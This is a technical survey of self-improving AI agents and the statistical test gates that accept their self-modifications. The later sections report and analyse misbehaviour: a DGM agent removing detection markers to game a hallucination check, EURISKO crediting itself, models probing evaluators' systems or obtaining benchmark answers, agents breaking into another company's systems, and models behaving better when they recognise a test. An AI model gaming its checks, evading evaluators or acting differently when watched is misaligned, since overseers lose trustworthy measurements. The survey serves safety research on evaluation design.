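estimated CMP = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade.

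Suppose agent A has passed 30 of 50 tests and agent B has passed 20 of 50. A's descendants have passed 60 of 150, and B's have passed 100 of 150. Combining each agent's results with its descendants' gives estimates of 90/200 = 45% for A and 120/200 = 60% for B, so HGM is more likely to choose B as the next parent, although A is the better coder.

For each agent, HGM draws a random number from a distribution centred near the agent's estimate, and it picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide if the agent's clade has taken few tests and narrow if it has taken many, so an agent with a little-tested clade can be picked even if another agent has a higher estimate.

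HGM also tests agents one task at a time. After N tests, it creates a new agent if the archive has no more than N^0.6 members, and otherwise it gives an existing agent another test. A budget of 800 tests allows about 55 agents. If every new agent had to attempt all 60 tasks, the same budget would cover only 13. HGM chooses the final agent by comparing estimates near the bottom of the plausible range for each agent's pass rate. By this standard, an agent that has passed 50 of 60 tests beats one that has passed 3 of 3.

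### How far this recovers the Gödel machine's comparison

A benchmark score ignores the later rewrites that a Gödel machine's target theorem counts, and CMP brings them back. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance matters, so the system earns nothing during the search.
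- The expected result of a test does not depend on when the agent takes it or what happened before.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known budget.

After each modification, the machine then only has to decide whether to continue from the parent or the child. CMP is the value of each option, and a Gödel machine would choose the one with the higher value.

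The assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard, especially the restriction to a single life and the computation needed to search for proofs. HGM also only estimates CMP, by averaging over the tests that existing descendants have taken, while true CMP depends on the best descendant the search will eventually find. For an agent with no children, HGM can use only that agent's own test results.

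The estimate nevertheless predicted later success better than an agent's own score did. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant. The correlation was 0.78 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more test results counted for more. Without that weighting, the SWE-bench figure falls to 0.51, compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM. Each figure comes from the method's own search, so the three methods were not evaluated on the same agents.

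With a budget of 800 tests on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM's best agent reached 56.7%, the DGM's 53.3% and SICA's 50.0%. All three methods started at 40%. The final scores correspond to 34, 32 and 30 tasks solved, and gaps of two tasks could easily be chance. SICA stopped making progress after 360 tests because its prompts became too long for the model. HGM's saving in computing time is clearer, since it used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231.

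A larger run used all 500 tasks of the benchmark and 8,000 tests, and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent solved 40.1% of tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent. At least some of the improvement therefore carried over to new problems.

One of HGM's agents rewrote itself to make several rounds of changes in response to a single instruction, and HGM tested only the result of the last round. On a small scale, this shows that an accepted change can alter the process that produces later ones, even when the agent cannot edit the benchmark or the search.

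### Hyperagents and the boundary of what can change

The DGM uses a fixed prompt to turn logs into proposals, and its design relies on coding being both the skill tested and the skill needed for self-modification. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that learns to write better poems but does not thereby become better at editing its own code. Their system, DGM-Hyperagents, therefore combines a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself, in one editable program.

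The system could now change much more of itself:

| System | What lets a version continue | Who or what evaluates it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | It has the highest score so far | The whole benchmark | Language model, benchmark, selection rule |
| Gödel Agent | The agent keeps the edit | The agent, using task feedback | Language model, task scoring |
| DGM | It runs and can edit code | Staged benchmark tests | Language model, benchmark, selection rule, prompt for proposals |
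| HGM | It joins the archive; its clade's results decide how often it is a parent | Single tasks, chosen as the search proceeds | Language models, benchmark, search procedure |
| Hyperagents | It runs; its score decides how often it is a parent | Staged tests in each subject area | Language model, task data, evaluator, number of iterations, selection rule |

A hyperagent can edit its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, along with the procedure for proposing further edits. It cannot edit the evaluator or the other items in the last column, partly to stop it from gaming the evaluation. The only exception is a preliminary experiment in which it could modify the selection rule. A Gödel machine, by contrast, may rewrite even its own proof check.

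On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the DGM, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. It also worked on tasks other than coding, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from zero to 71%, but the zero is misleading because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format. The original DGM stayed at zero. When people rewrote the DGM's proposal prompt for the new tasks, it reached 59%, which was not significantly worse than the hyperagents' 71%.

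A separate experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them the new task of grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce 50 new task agents. The best of these typically graded 63% of solutions correctly, while the original meta agent typically achieved nothing in the same number of attempts. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 62%, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 10%, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which makes the edits.

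This is better evidence of improved self-modification than a rising coding score because it measures the ability directly, but it is still limited. The starting graders also failed to produce answers in the required format, so part of the gain may come from a meta agent that repairs such failures. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, runs that started with evolved hyperagents reached 64%, compared with 61% for runs that started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant.

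Some hyperagents also wrote code to record scores and compare recent versions with earlier ones. Others kept notes, one of which recorded that a version was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, and that a later correction had gone too far the other way. These records guide the next proposal, so the program has in effect built an informal evaluator that it can edit freely, though the official score still comes from outside the program.

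### Replacing the evaluator as well

The Mendel Gödel Machine, from later in 2026, keeps HGM's search but changes how agents propose edits. Its predecessors base each edit on one failed task. The new system can also compare an agent's work on two tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare two agents' work on the same task to learn why one succeeded. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, also from later in 2026, as improving the search strategy and leaving the coding agent unchanged, whereas the DGM does the reverse.

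*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) allows the evaluator to change too. This is useful for tasks without a benchmark, such as writing a research paper, where another AI agent has to act as the judge. If writers and judges could change freely together, they might drift towards papers that only these judges like. The search therefore runs in periods, and the judge stays the same within each one. At the end of a period, the system compares the current judge with its challengers on a fixed set of examples labelled by people, such as real decisions to accept or reject papers. A challenger replaces the current judge only if its estimated score is higher. After a replacement, the system deletes every result that depended on the old judge, because scores from different judges are not comparable.

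The replacement rule is itself a test gate, and its guarantee depends on how accurately it measures the judges. Let Q be a judge's true score on the fixed examples. If every estimate is within η of the true value, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

With errors of up to 2 percentage points, for example, a new judge could be as much as 4 points worse than the old one. The bound also covers only agreement with the labelled examples, so a judge can match past decisions about human papers and still be too lenient towards papers by AI. Iacob and colleagues found this kind of bias and reduced it by also rewarding new judges for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier judge had accepted.

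Changing the evaluator also helped where a benchmark already existed. On a set of programming tasks called DeepSWE, the system added an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests. Its best agent solved 82.1% of the tasks held back from the search, compared with 75.0% for a version of HGM with a fixed evaluator. In paper writing, a panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of the papers, up from 21.8%.

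The code that runs the search and computes the scores stays fixed, and so do the labelled examples. Agents can therefore influence which judge evaluates them next, but a new judge must still pass a test that neither it nor the agents can change.

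## How often noisy tests accept a harmful change

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of tasks. An agent that can solve 40% of all tasks of some kind will usually solve somewhat more or fewer than 24 out of 60 drawn at random. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

√( p(1 − p)/n ),

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. If p is 40%, the standard error is about 6.3 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200.

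Errors of this size matter because successive versions of an agent often differ by only a few points. Suppose a parent solves 40% of tasks and a candidate solves 38%, and each attempts its own random set of 60 tasks. The candidate will get the higher score more than a third of the time, and a gate that accepts any higher score will then replace the parent with a worse agent.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

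Luck has a larger effect when a search picks the best of many scores. Suppose 80 candidates all have a true success rate of 40%, and each attempts 60 independently drawn tasks. The highest score will average about 55%.

If the apparent winner then attempts 140 new tasks, it will solve about 40% of them. Its score on all 200 tasks will be about 44.5%, because that total includes its lucky score on the first 60. Staged tests like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore reduce this selection bias, but only the score on the new tasks is unbiased.

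Selection bias alone cannot explain the DGM's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. With 80 candidates that all had a true rate of 20%, the best score on 60 tasks would average about 33%. The DGM also tested its agents on the same tasks, so an easy or difficult sample affected all of them. But later agents could adapt to those particular tasks.

### How many tasks a small gain requires

Suppose a gate should accept a candidate with no gain at most 5% of the time, and one with a true gain of 2 points 80% of the time. If the two versions attempt separate random samples, each needs about

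n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.02² ≈ 7,400 tasks.

The 5% and 80% requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors. Detecting a gain of 1 point would take four times as many tasks.

A paired comparison, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, can reduce the number of tasks needed, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. Suppose only the candidate solves 6% of all tasks, and only the parent solves another 4%. The gain is again 2 points, but about 1,500 tasks are now enough. If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would differ on about 48% of tasks and pairing would save nothing. Agents built on language models fall between these two cases, because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

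### Errors over many changes

Suppose a gate has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each candidate that is no improvement. If it tests 100 such candidates and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The share of accepted changes that are mistakes also depends on how often the proposer finds a real improvement. Suppose 10 proposals in 100 are improvements, and the gate accepts 80% of those and 5% of the rest. On average, it accepts 8 improvements and 4.5 other changes, so more than a third of the accepted changes are mistakes despite the 5% false-acceptance rate.

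### Reusing the same tests

One remedy is to keep some tasks out of the search and use them only to check a candidate at the end. But once scores on these tasks decide which agent produces the next candidate, the search starts adapting to them, and an agent that keeps every change that happens to raise its held-out score can end up fitted to those tasks.

Dwork and colleagues, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), proposed a reusable holdout. Researchers may use the training data freely, but can consult the held-out data only through an algorithm that limits what they can learn from it. The guarantee against overfitting holds because the whole exchange can be described briefly, so it cannot reveal much about the held-out data.

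Suppose a fixed program proposes 100 candidates in sequence and learns only whether the gate accepted each one. If the gate closes after three acceptances, there are 166,751 possible sequences of answers, so at most about 17 million different candidates could come up. The designer can make the test strict enough to cover all of them at once. By a standard bound, the number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so covering them all takes about 6.5 times as many tasks as a single test with a 5% error rate. It would take about 24 times as many without the limit on acceptances, and about 250 times as many in total if new tasks were drawn for each of the 100 candidates.

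A gate that reports exact scores reveals more, since a score on 200 tasks has 201 possible values. The DGM reveals even more, because it uses detailed test results to propose changes. Even a reusable holdout eventually becomes unreliable. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out examples.

### An error budget for all future changes

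Another remedy is the shrinking error allowance used in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*. If the total error budget is δ, for example, candidate k can get a share proportional to 1/k²:

δₖ = 6δ/(π²k²).

The shares add up to δ even if the series never ends. The chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most δ, whether or not the errors are independent.

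Later candidates need stronger evidence because their shares are smaller. Suppose each task gives a difference between −1 and 1 in the two versions' scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, then allows the gate to accept an observed gain of Δ if

n > 2 ln(1/δₖ)/Δ².

With a total budget of 5%, the approximate numbers of tasks are:

| Candidate | Share of the budget | Tasks for a 10-point gain | Tasks for a 2-point gain |
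|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 700 | 17,500 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 1,620 | 40,500 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 2,540 | 63,500 |
| 1,000th | 0.000003% | 3,460 | 86,500 |

The share falls by a factor of 100 from one row to the next, but the number of tasks rises by a constant amount because it depends on the logarithm of k. Small gains require many tasks even in the first row. These numbers are larger than the earlier estimate of 1,500 paired tasks, partly because Hoeffding's inequality does not use how often the two versions agree.

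### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) of Wu and colleagues builds an error budget into a gate. It was designed to work with any source of proposals:

1. A proposer suggests a change, such as a new setting for training an image classifier.
2. SGM runs the current version and the candidate under matched conditions, for example with the same random seeds, and records the difference for each pair.
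3. A statistical test measures how strongly these differences support the candidate.
4. SGM installs the candidate if the evidence passes a threshold set by the error budget. Otherwise it keeps the current version.

By default, the test works like a series of bets, though it can use Hoeffding's inequality instead. A tester might start with $1 and bet a fifth of the money on the candidate before each comparison. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are not favourable, so the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. For an error rate of 5%, SGM can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches $20, for example after 17 straight wins, without fixing the number of comparisons in advance.

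SGM guarantees that the probability of ever accepting a harmful change is at most δ. This holds only if the paired differences stay within known limits, the pairs are independent, and the evaluation doesn't change over time. To avoid wasting its error budget, δ, SGM can allocate it only to candidates that pass a short screening test and go on to a full one.

The 2025 version's betting rule was flawed because it carried money over from one candidate to the next. After a good candidate had raised the total above the threshold, a bad one could start above it and be accepted on its predecessor's evidence. In simulations that Wu and colleagues added in a 2026 revision, every candidate starts with $1.

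In the revision, Wu and colleagues also withdrew much of their original evidence that SGM could recognize improvements. They had reported that it accepted a gain of 5.51 points on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, after 30 paired training runs. That figure came from a comparison with a different baseline, and the matched pairs show a gain of 1.54 points. With 30 pairs and a 10% error rate, Hoeffding's inequality would require an observed gain of about 39 points, unless large differences could be ruled out in advance. They also no longer count the acceptances they had reported on CIFAR-10 and on a simulated moon-landing task.

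Some rejections in the original experiments were sensible. On ImageNet-100, another image dataset, one change gained 2.9 points in a short trial with four seeds but lost 4.0 points in a longer trial with twelve. Noise may not be the only reason for the reversal, since a setting can help in short training runs and hurt in long ones.

In a newer experiment, a program chose how finely to divide an interval when calculating integrals. When it adopted changes after the screening test alone, 76.5% of runs at one accuracy level accepted at least one harmful change, but none did when it also used a full test.

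Another simulation measured the cost of this protection. Wu and colleagues considered a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons, which is an average gain of 0.1 when a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The gate had a total error budget of 5% and could make up to 512 comparisons per candidate. They calculated the chance that it would accept this candidate in a full test, and the highest chance any test could offer under the same limits:

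| Position in the series of full tests | SGM's test | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Most of the decline comes from the shrinking budget and the fixed number of comparisons, though a better test would help. Wu and colleagues prove that under these conditions, the gate will almost certainly accept only a finite number of changes, even if the proposer keeps finding improvements forever. Letting the number of comparisons grow with the logarithm of k, as in the earlier table, would avoid this.

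### Limiting the share of bad changes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a gate, TRUST, that allows some errors in exchange for more improvements. TRUST limits the "false evolution rate", the expected proportion of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. In the main experiments, the limit was 30% and a loss of at least 10 points counted as unacceptable.

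TRUST also uses bets, but each accepted change makes the next test easier to pass, because a single mistake is a smaller proportion of a larger number of accepted changes. With a 30% error budget spread evenly over 30 rounds, bets on the first candidate have to turn $1 into $100. The target falls to $50 after one acceptance and $25 after three. A language model can adjust these targets before each test if a proposal looks especially promising or risky, and the guarantee holds even if its adjustments are poor.

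The gate draws its tests from the same pool in every round, so it requires stronger evidence when a task is likely to have appeared before. The guarantee depends on this correction being large enough, but Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right size from data. In one setting, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement was 23.3% without the correction, 10% at the standard strength, and 0% at three times that strength.

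One experiment compared several gates on three benchmarks with two language models, using five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. A greedy gate accepted every candidate that scored higher on the validation tasks. On average, 45.6% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. One version of SGM's gate accepted none of 900 proposals, and another accepted three.

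The final results differed much less than the error rates. Agents gained an average of 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the greedy gate, which also accepted many more of the real improvements. Gao and colleagues measured improvement on 300 separate tasks, so a small change could be classed as an improvement or not by chance. A greedy gate may be good enough when errors are small and later changes can make up for them.

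TRUST's formal guarantee is also weaker than its measured results. Ten accepted changes that each lower performance by 5 points would lower it by 50 points in total, but none would count as an unacceptable loss.

### When self-improvement makes learning unreliable

An agent that changes how it learns can also make its future scores less reliable. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent whose utility depends on how well it fits a finite set of data. The agent changes itself whenever it can prove that the change will immediately raise this utility. A Gödel machine's target theorem, by contrast, covers the rest of the machine's life.

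The agent learns by choosing a predictor from a family of predictors. A larger family can fit the available data better, but the fit is then weaker evidence of how the predictor will perform on new data. The usual measure of a family's capacity is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples to which it can assign every possible combination of labels. For example, the rules that label a number positive if it lies above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative.

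Wang, Dorchen and Jin ask when a self-modifying agent keeps the guarantee that, given enough examples from any distribution, it will probably get close to the best predictor in its family. The 2025 version of their paper required the capacity (VC dimension) of each family the agent can reach to stay within a single finite limit. The revised version, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), requires a finite limit on the capacity of all the reachable families combined. The difference matters because an agent could consider just one predictor at a time, which gives each family a VC dimension of 0, and still reach every possible predictor through a series of changes.

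If the utility function also gives even a small bonus for capacity, the agent may keep enlarging its family until the guarantee is lost. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call this conflict the utility-learning tension. Their remedy is a gate with two conditions:

- The candidate's measured error on validation data must be lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ.
- The candidate must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

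Here ε is the largest measurement error that the designers expect for any predictor in the family, and τ is the smallest true improvement they will accept. The first condition contains 2ε because both measurements can be off by as much as ε. If ε is 3 points and τ is 1, the measured improvement must be at least 7 points, and the true improvement is then at least 1. This minimum true improvement also limits the number of changes. If the agent starts with an error rate of 40% and the best predictor in the family has 25%, the gate can accept at most 15 changes.

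The gate can test any number of candidates on the same validation data, because ε covers the whole family at once. The designers must choose the family and the thresholds before seeing the data. The agent must also be unable to change the gate in any way that breaks the limit on capacity.

In a small experiment with artificial data, the agent could use increasingly complex polynomials. Its final test error was 0.350 with the two-part gate, compared with 0.409 for an agent that accepted any increase in capacity that did not worsen its fit to the training data. The two agents differed in both parts of the gate, so the comparison does not show how much the capacity limit contributed.

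Present-day agents would have great difficulty staying within this limit. Suppose the language model stays fixed and the agent can write any scaffold of 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. By the standard bound, the agent would need about 11 million validation tasks to guarantee an ε of 5 points for every such scaffold. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern neural networks often do much better on new data than such worst-case bounds predict. An agent that exceeds the limit therefore loses the guarantee but may still learn.

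*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety training, which also relies on an agent learning from a limited number of corrections. It argues that an agent could improve itself into a state where those corrections no longer work reliably. The concern is reasonable, but the theorem shows only that a worst-case guarantee is lost, which is much weaker than showing that the agent will resist correction.

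### What a statistical bound covers

All these bounds concern the average of a measured quantity over the tasks from which the sample comes. Suppose 90% of a benchmark's tasks are in Python, and a change raises an agent's success rate by 5 points on those and lowers it by 20 points on the rest. The average gain is

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points,

so a large enough test will correctly accept the change. If only half of the users' tasks are in Python, the same change lowers the success rate by 7.5 points.

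The population that a bound covers can be as narrow as the test set. In one of their newer experiments, Wu and colleagues draw images at random from a fixed pool. Their bound concerns the average over that pool, so it remains valid however often an image recurs. It would also remain valid for a candidate that passed because it had memorized the right answer for every image.

An average score can also hide rare failures. If a change makes an agent delete a user's files on one task in 1,000, a test with 200 tasks will miss the problem about 82% of the time. A larger sample would probably include such a task, but the deletion would lower the score only if the scoring program checked for it.

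Testers also cannot determine an agent's objective by using a larger sample, and a bound on test performance does not apply to a candidate that behaves differently when it is not being tested.

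## Agents that alter or recognise their own tests

The statistical bounds assume that a candidate can change its score only by doing the tasks better or worse. Lenat's EURISKO, an early program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, had already violated this assumption. Each rule had a numerical worth that rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. In a 1983 paper, Lenat described a new rule that quickly reached almost the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery.

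A longer trial would not have exposed the rule, because each new discovery would have raised the rule's worth. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent, since the rules could change any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He solved this with a small section of code that the rules could not modify.

### The experiment on invented tool calls

Zhang and colleagues met a similar problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) to stop agents from reporting work they had not done. When its input contained a very long record of earlier tool calls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests of a database feature had passed in a thousandth of a second and explained what each had verified, although none of the tests had run.

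The search worked as in the main experiments, but each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that invents tool calls on one task is likely to do so on others. For each task, an agent received up to 1 point for avoiding invented tool calls. If the logs contained no invented calls, it could receive up to 1 more point for using tools in every call to the language model. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks, from 0 to 2.

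The agent's code put special markers around the record of each real call to help detect invented ones. A model that imitated these records would copy the markers too, so the check searched the model's own text for them. Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 150 iterations. One lineage reached 1.67, or 5 of the 6 available points, by reducing the problem. Its agents first kept better records of tool calls, then tried remedies such as deleting a reported result from the text if no tool had run. Another lineage reached the full 2.0 after only two modifications. Its last edit removed the markers and stored the tool calls in a different format, so the check found no copied markers even though the agent had not solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues call this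 objective hacking, raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

The check in effect measures a product of two numbers:

measured rate = h × d,

where h is how often the model invents a tool call and d is the share of these cases that the check detects. Suppose that h is 60% and d is 95%, so the measured rate is 57%. A real repair that lowers h to 10% brings the measured rate down to 9.5%. Removing the markers lowers d to zero, which gives a perfect result while h is still 60%. Running the check on a million tasks instead of three would measure the product more precisely, but it would still rank the second agent above the first.

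The edit may not have been an attempt to cheat. A comment in the new code describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which is ordinary tidying. A search that ranks agents by score will favour such an edit whatever the reason for it.

Zhang and colleagues report, without giving rates, that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions. Hiding the functions reduced the hacking but did not end it, because the check depended on markers produced by code that the agents could edit. Instructing the agents to leave the markers alone did not prevent the edit either.

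### What to keep out of the agent's reach

To protect an evaluator, a designer has to protect everything that affects its verdict:

| Part | What a candidate could do if it could change this part | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Test code | Delete or weaken the tests it fails | Run a separate copy after the agent has finished |
| Logs | Remove the signs of a failure | Let the sandbox record what the agent does |
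| Scoring program | Return the highest score for any result | Run it where the agent cannot write |
| Selection rule | Make itself the parent of every new candidate | Keep it in the program that runs the search |

In the tool-use experiment, the sandbox could have kept its own list of the commands that ran, which no edit to the agent would have affected. The evaluator could then have compared the agent's text with this list. Protecting an evaluator in this way prevents tampering, but an agent can still exploit a badly chosen score, in this case by running a pointless command in every call to collect the second point.

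A designer also has to decide what the agent may read. An agent that can read the tests but not change them can write code that passes those tests and fails on other inputs. Hiding the tests completely would deprive the search of useful feedback, and an agent can still reason about tests it cannot see. In research published in March 2026, OpenAI gave a model an impossible programming task. The model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and whether they would catch its workaround.

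Separate files are not enough to protect a test if the agent has network access. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model taking the test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model in some cases recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of information that is hard to find on the web, and obtained its answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026.

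None of these agents was trying to get a rewrite of itself accepted. But a test gate gives candidates the same kind of tasks and keeps those that score well, so a successful trick can pass to their descendants.

### Whether any part should stay fixed

Schmidhuber left all of the Gödel machine's software open to change so that every part could be improved. He saw no need for separate protection of the proof check, because the target theorem already covers the harm that a weaker check would later do.

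The argument for leaving no part of the machine fixed depends on the proof covering the rest of the machine's life. A benchmark run covers only its own tasks, so a change can weaken the tests for later versions without lowering the score. The argument therefore does not apply when changes are approved by testing instead of proof. Even with proof, it requires true axioms and a utility function that does not reward misleading sensor readings.

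Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring the opposite approach, in which an unmodifiable part of the system can evaluate the rest and halt it. They raise this when discussing agents with built-in safety principles, because a self-modifying agent may have no incentive to keep such principles. They have not built this component, which would need to control the processes that run the agent and receive records that the agent cannot alter.

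A fixed overseer would also need the right grounds for halting an agent. The agent that had removed the markers had the best result in the experiment, so its score gave no reason to stop it. The code change, which the DGM's archive preserved, was better evidence. The overseer might therefore have to examine edits as well as scores, and people would need a way to correct it when it was wrong. This is compatible with an "unmodifiable" overseer if the word means that the agent cannot change it but its designers can.

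In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues say they kept the DGM's archive and selection rule fixed because their computing budget was limited. They think this might slow self-improvement and would like future agents to modify these parts too, though that could require exponentially more computation. Agents could then influence which of them continue, so the overseer would have to remain outside the part they could edit.

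### Candidates with the same test record

Even a perfectly protected evaluator can accept a candidate that behaves well only in tests. Suppose candidate A always reports its failures truthfully, while candidate B does so during tests but conceals its failures from users. If the evaluator's decision depends only on behaviour during tests, it must accept both or reject both.

To make this exact, let r be a complete test record, containing every answer, action and measurement that the gate receives. Candidate A produces record r with probability P(r) and candidate B with probability Q(r). The gate accepts a candidate with record r with probability g(r), which is 0 or 1 for most gates but may lie between them if the gate makes random choices. The chances of acceptance are

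Pr(accept A) = Σ g(r)P(r) and Pr(accept B) = Σ g(r)Q(r),

where the sums run over all possible records. If P and Q are the same, so are the two sums, whatever the candidates do later.

If P and Q differ, the gap between the two chances is Σ g(r)[P(r) − Q(r)]. Since g(r) lies between 0 and 1, a gate makes this as large as possible by accepting exactly those records that A is more likely to produce than B. The gap then equals the statistical distance between the two sets of records:

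D = ½ Σ |P(r) − Q(r)|.

No gate that relies on these records can do better, so for every such gate

|Pr(accept A) − Pr(accept B)| ≤ D.

The distance D can be tiny even if B sometimes fails to recognise a test. Suppose B fails on one task in 10,000, independently, and behaves like A on all the others. Over 200 tasks, the chance of at least one failure is about 2%, so D is at most 2%. A gate that accepts A 90% of the time must then accept B at least 88% of the time. If B fails on one task in 100, the chance of at least one failure rises to 87%, and a gate may be able to tell A and B apart if the failures leave visible evidence.

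More tests help only if they give B new chances to lapse. B might recognise the sandbox, which is the same for every task. If it does so in 99% of test sessions and behaves well throughout those sessions, D is at most 1%, whether each session contains 200 tasks or 200,000.

The argument holds even if B has no concept of a test. A binary search whose sums overflow on very large arrays gives the same results as a correct one on every small array. If all the tests use small arrays, the two programs are equally likely to pass.

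A gate can overcome this limit by using evidence besides test results. Two candidates with identical results may have different code, and a reviewer might find a line in a scaffold that checks for the name of the test directory. Finding such a difference is much harder if it is in a language model's parameters, because nobody can read those like ordinary code.

### Evidence that models notice tests

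UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems easier to oversee are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. Current language models often consider whether they are in a test. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AISI findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test before its release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

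Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being evaluated to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

A model can become more likely to say that it is being tested even if developers don't train it on safety tests. OpenAI examined the part of its o3 model's training that aimed only to improve capabilities and contained no alignment tests. During this training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, this share stayed at zero. But reasoning about grading or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming, became more common on both kinds of test.

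OpenAI considered whether the model mentioned these subjects more only because its reasoning had become longer. In one scenario, about falsifying a log, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. In another, the model's awareness of evaluation grew during training when OpenAI told it that a high score would block its deployment, but not when it was told that a low score would. OpenAI suggests that reasoning about how a task is graded may generally help a model earn reward, so intensive training could favour it. A search over agents that selects for high scores might also favour it.

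Stated awareness is an imperfect measure because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a method in which an investigator also examines the model's internal activity, and a judge rates how strongly signs of test awareness connect to something the model does. On this measure, 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts passed Anthropic's threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

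### When awareness changes behaviour

A model that notices a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. cheema calls this evaluation invariance and argues that Anthropic has reported how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test, but not how much this changes its behaviour or in which direction. The difference matters for a gate. Let q be the share of tests that a model recognises, a its rate of bad behaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and b its rate when it does not. The tests will measure

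q × a + (1 − q) × b.

If the model never mistakes ordinary use for a test, its true rate there is b, and the tests understate that rate by q(b − a). The error is zero if the model never recognises a test, or if it recognises every test but behaves the same regardless.

An experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that b − a can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a programming task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when an added sentence said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If a model with Fable 5.2's two rates recognised 90% of its tests, the measured rate would be 9.7% instead of 34%.

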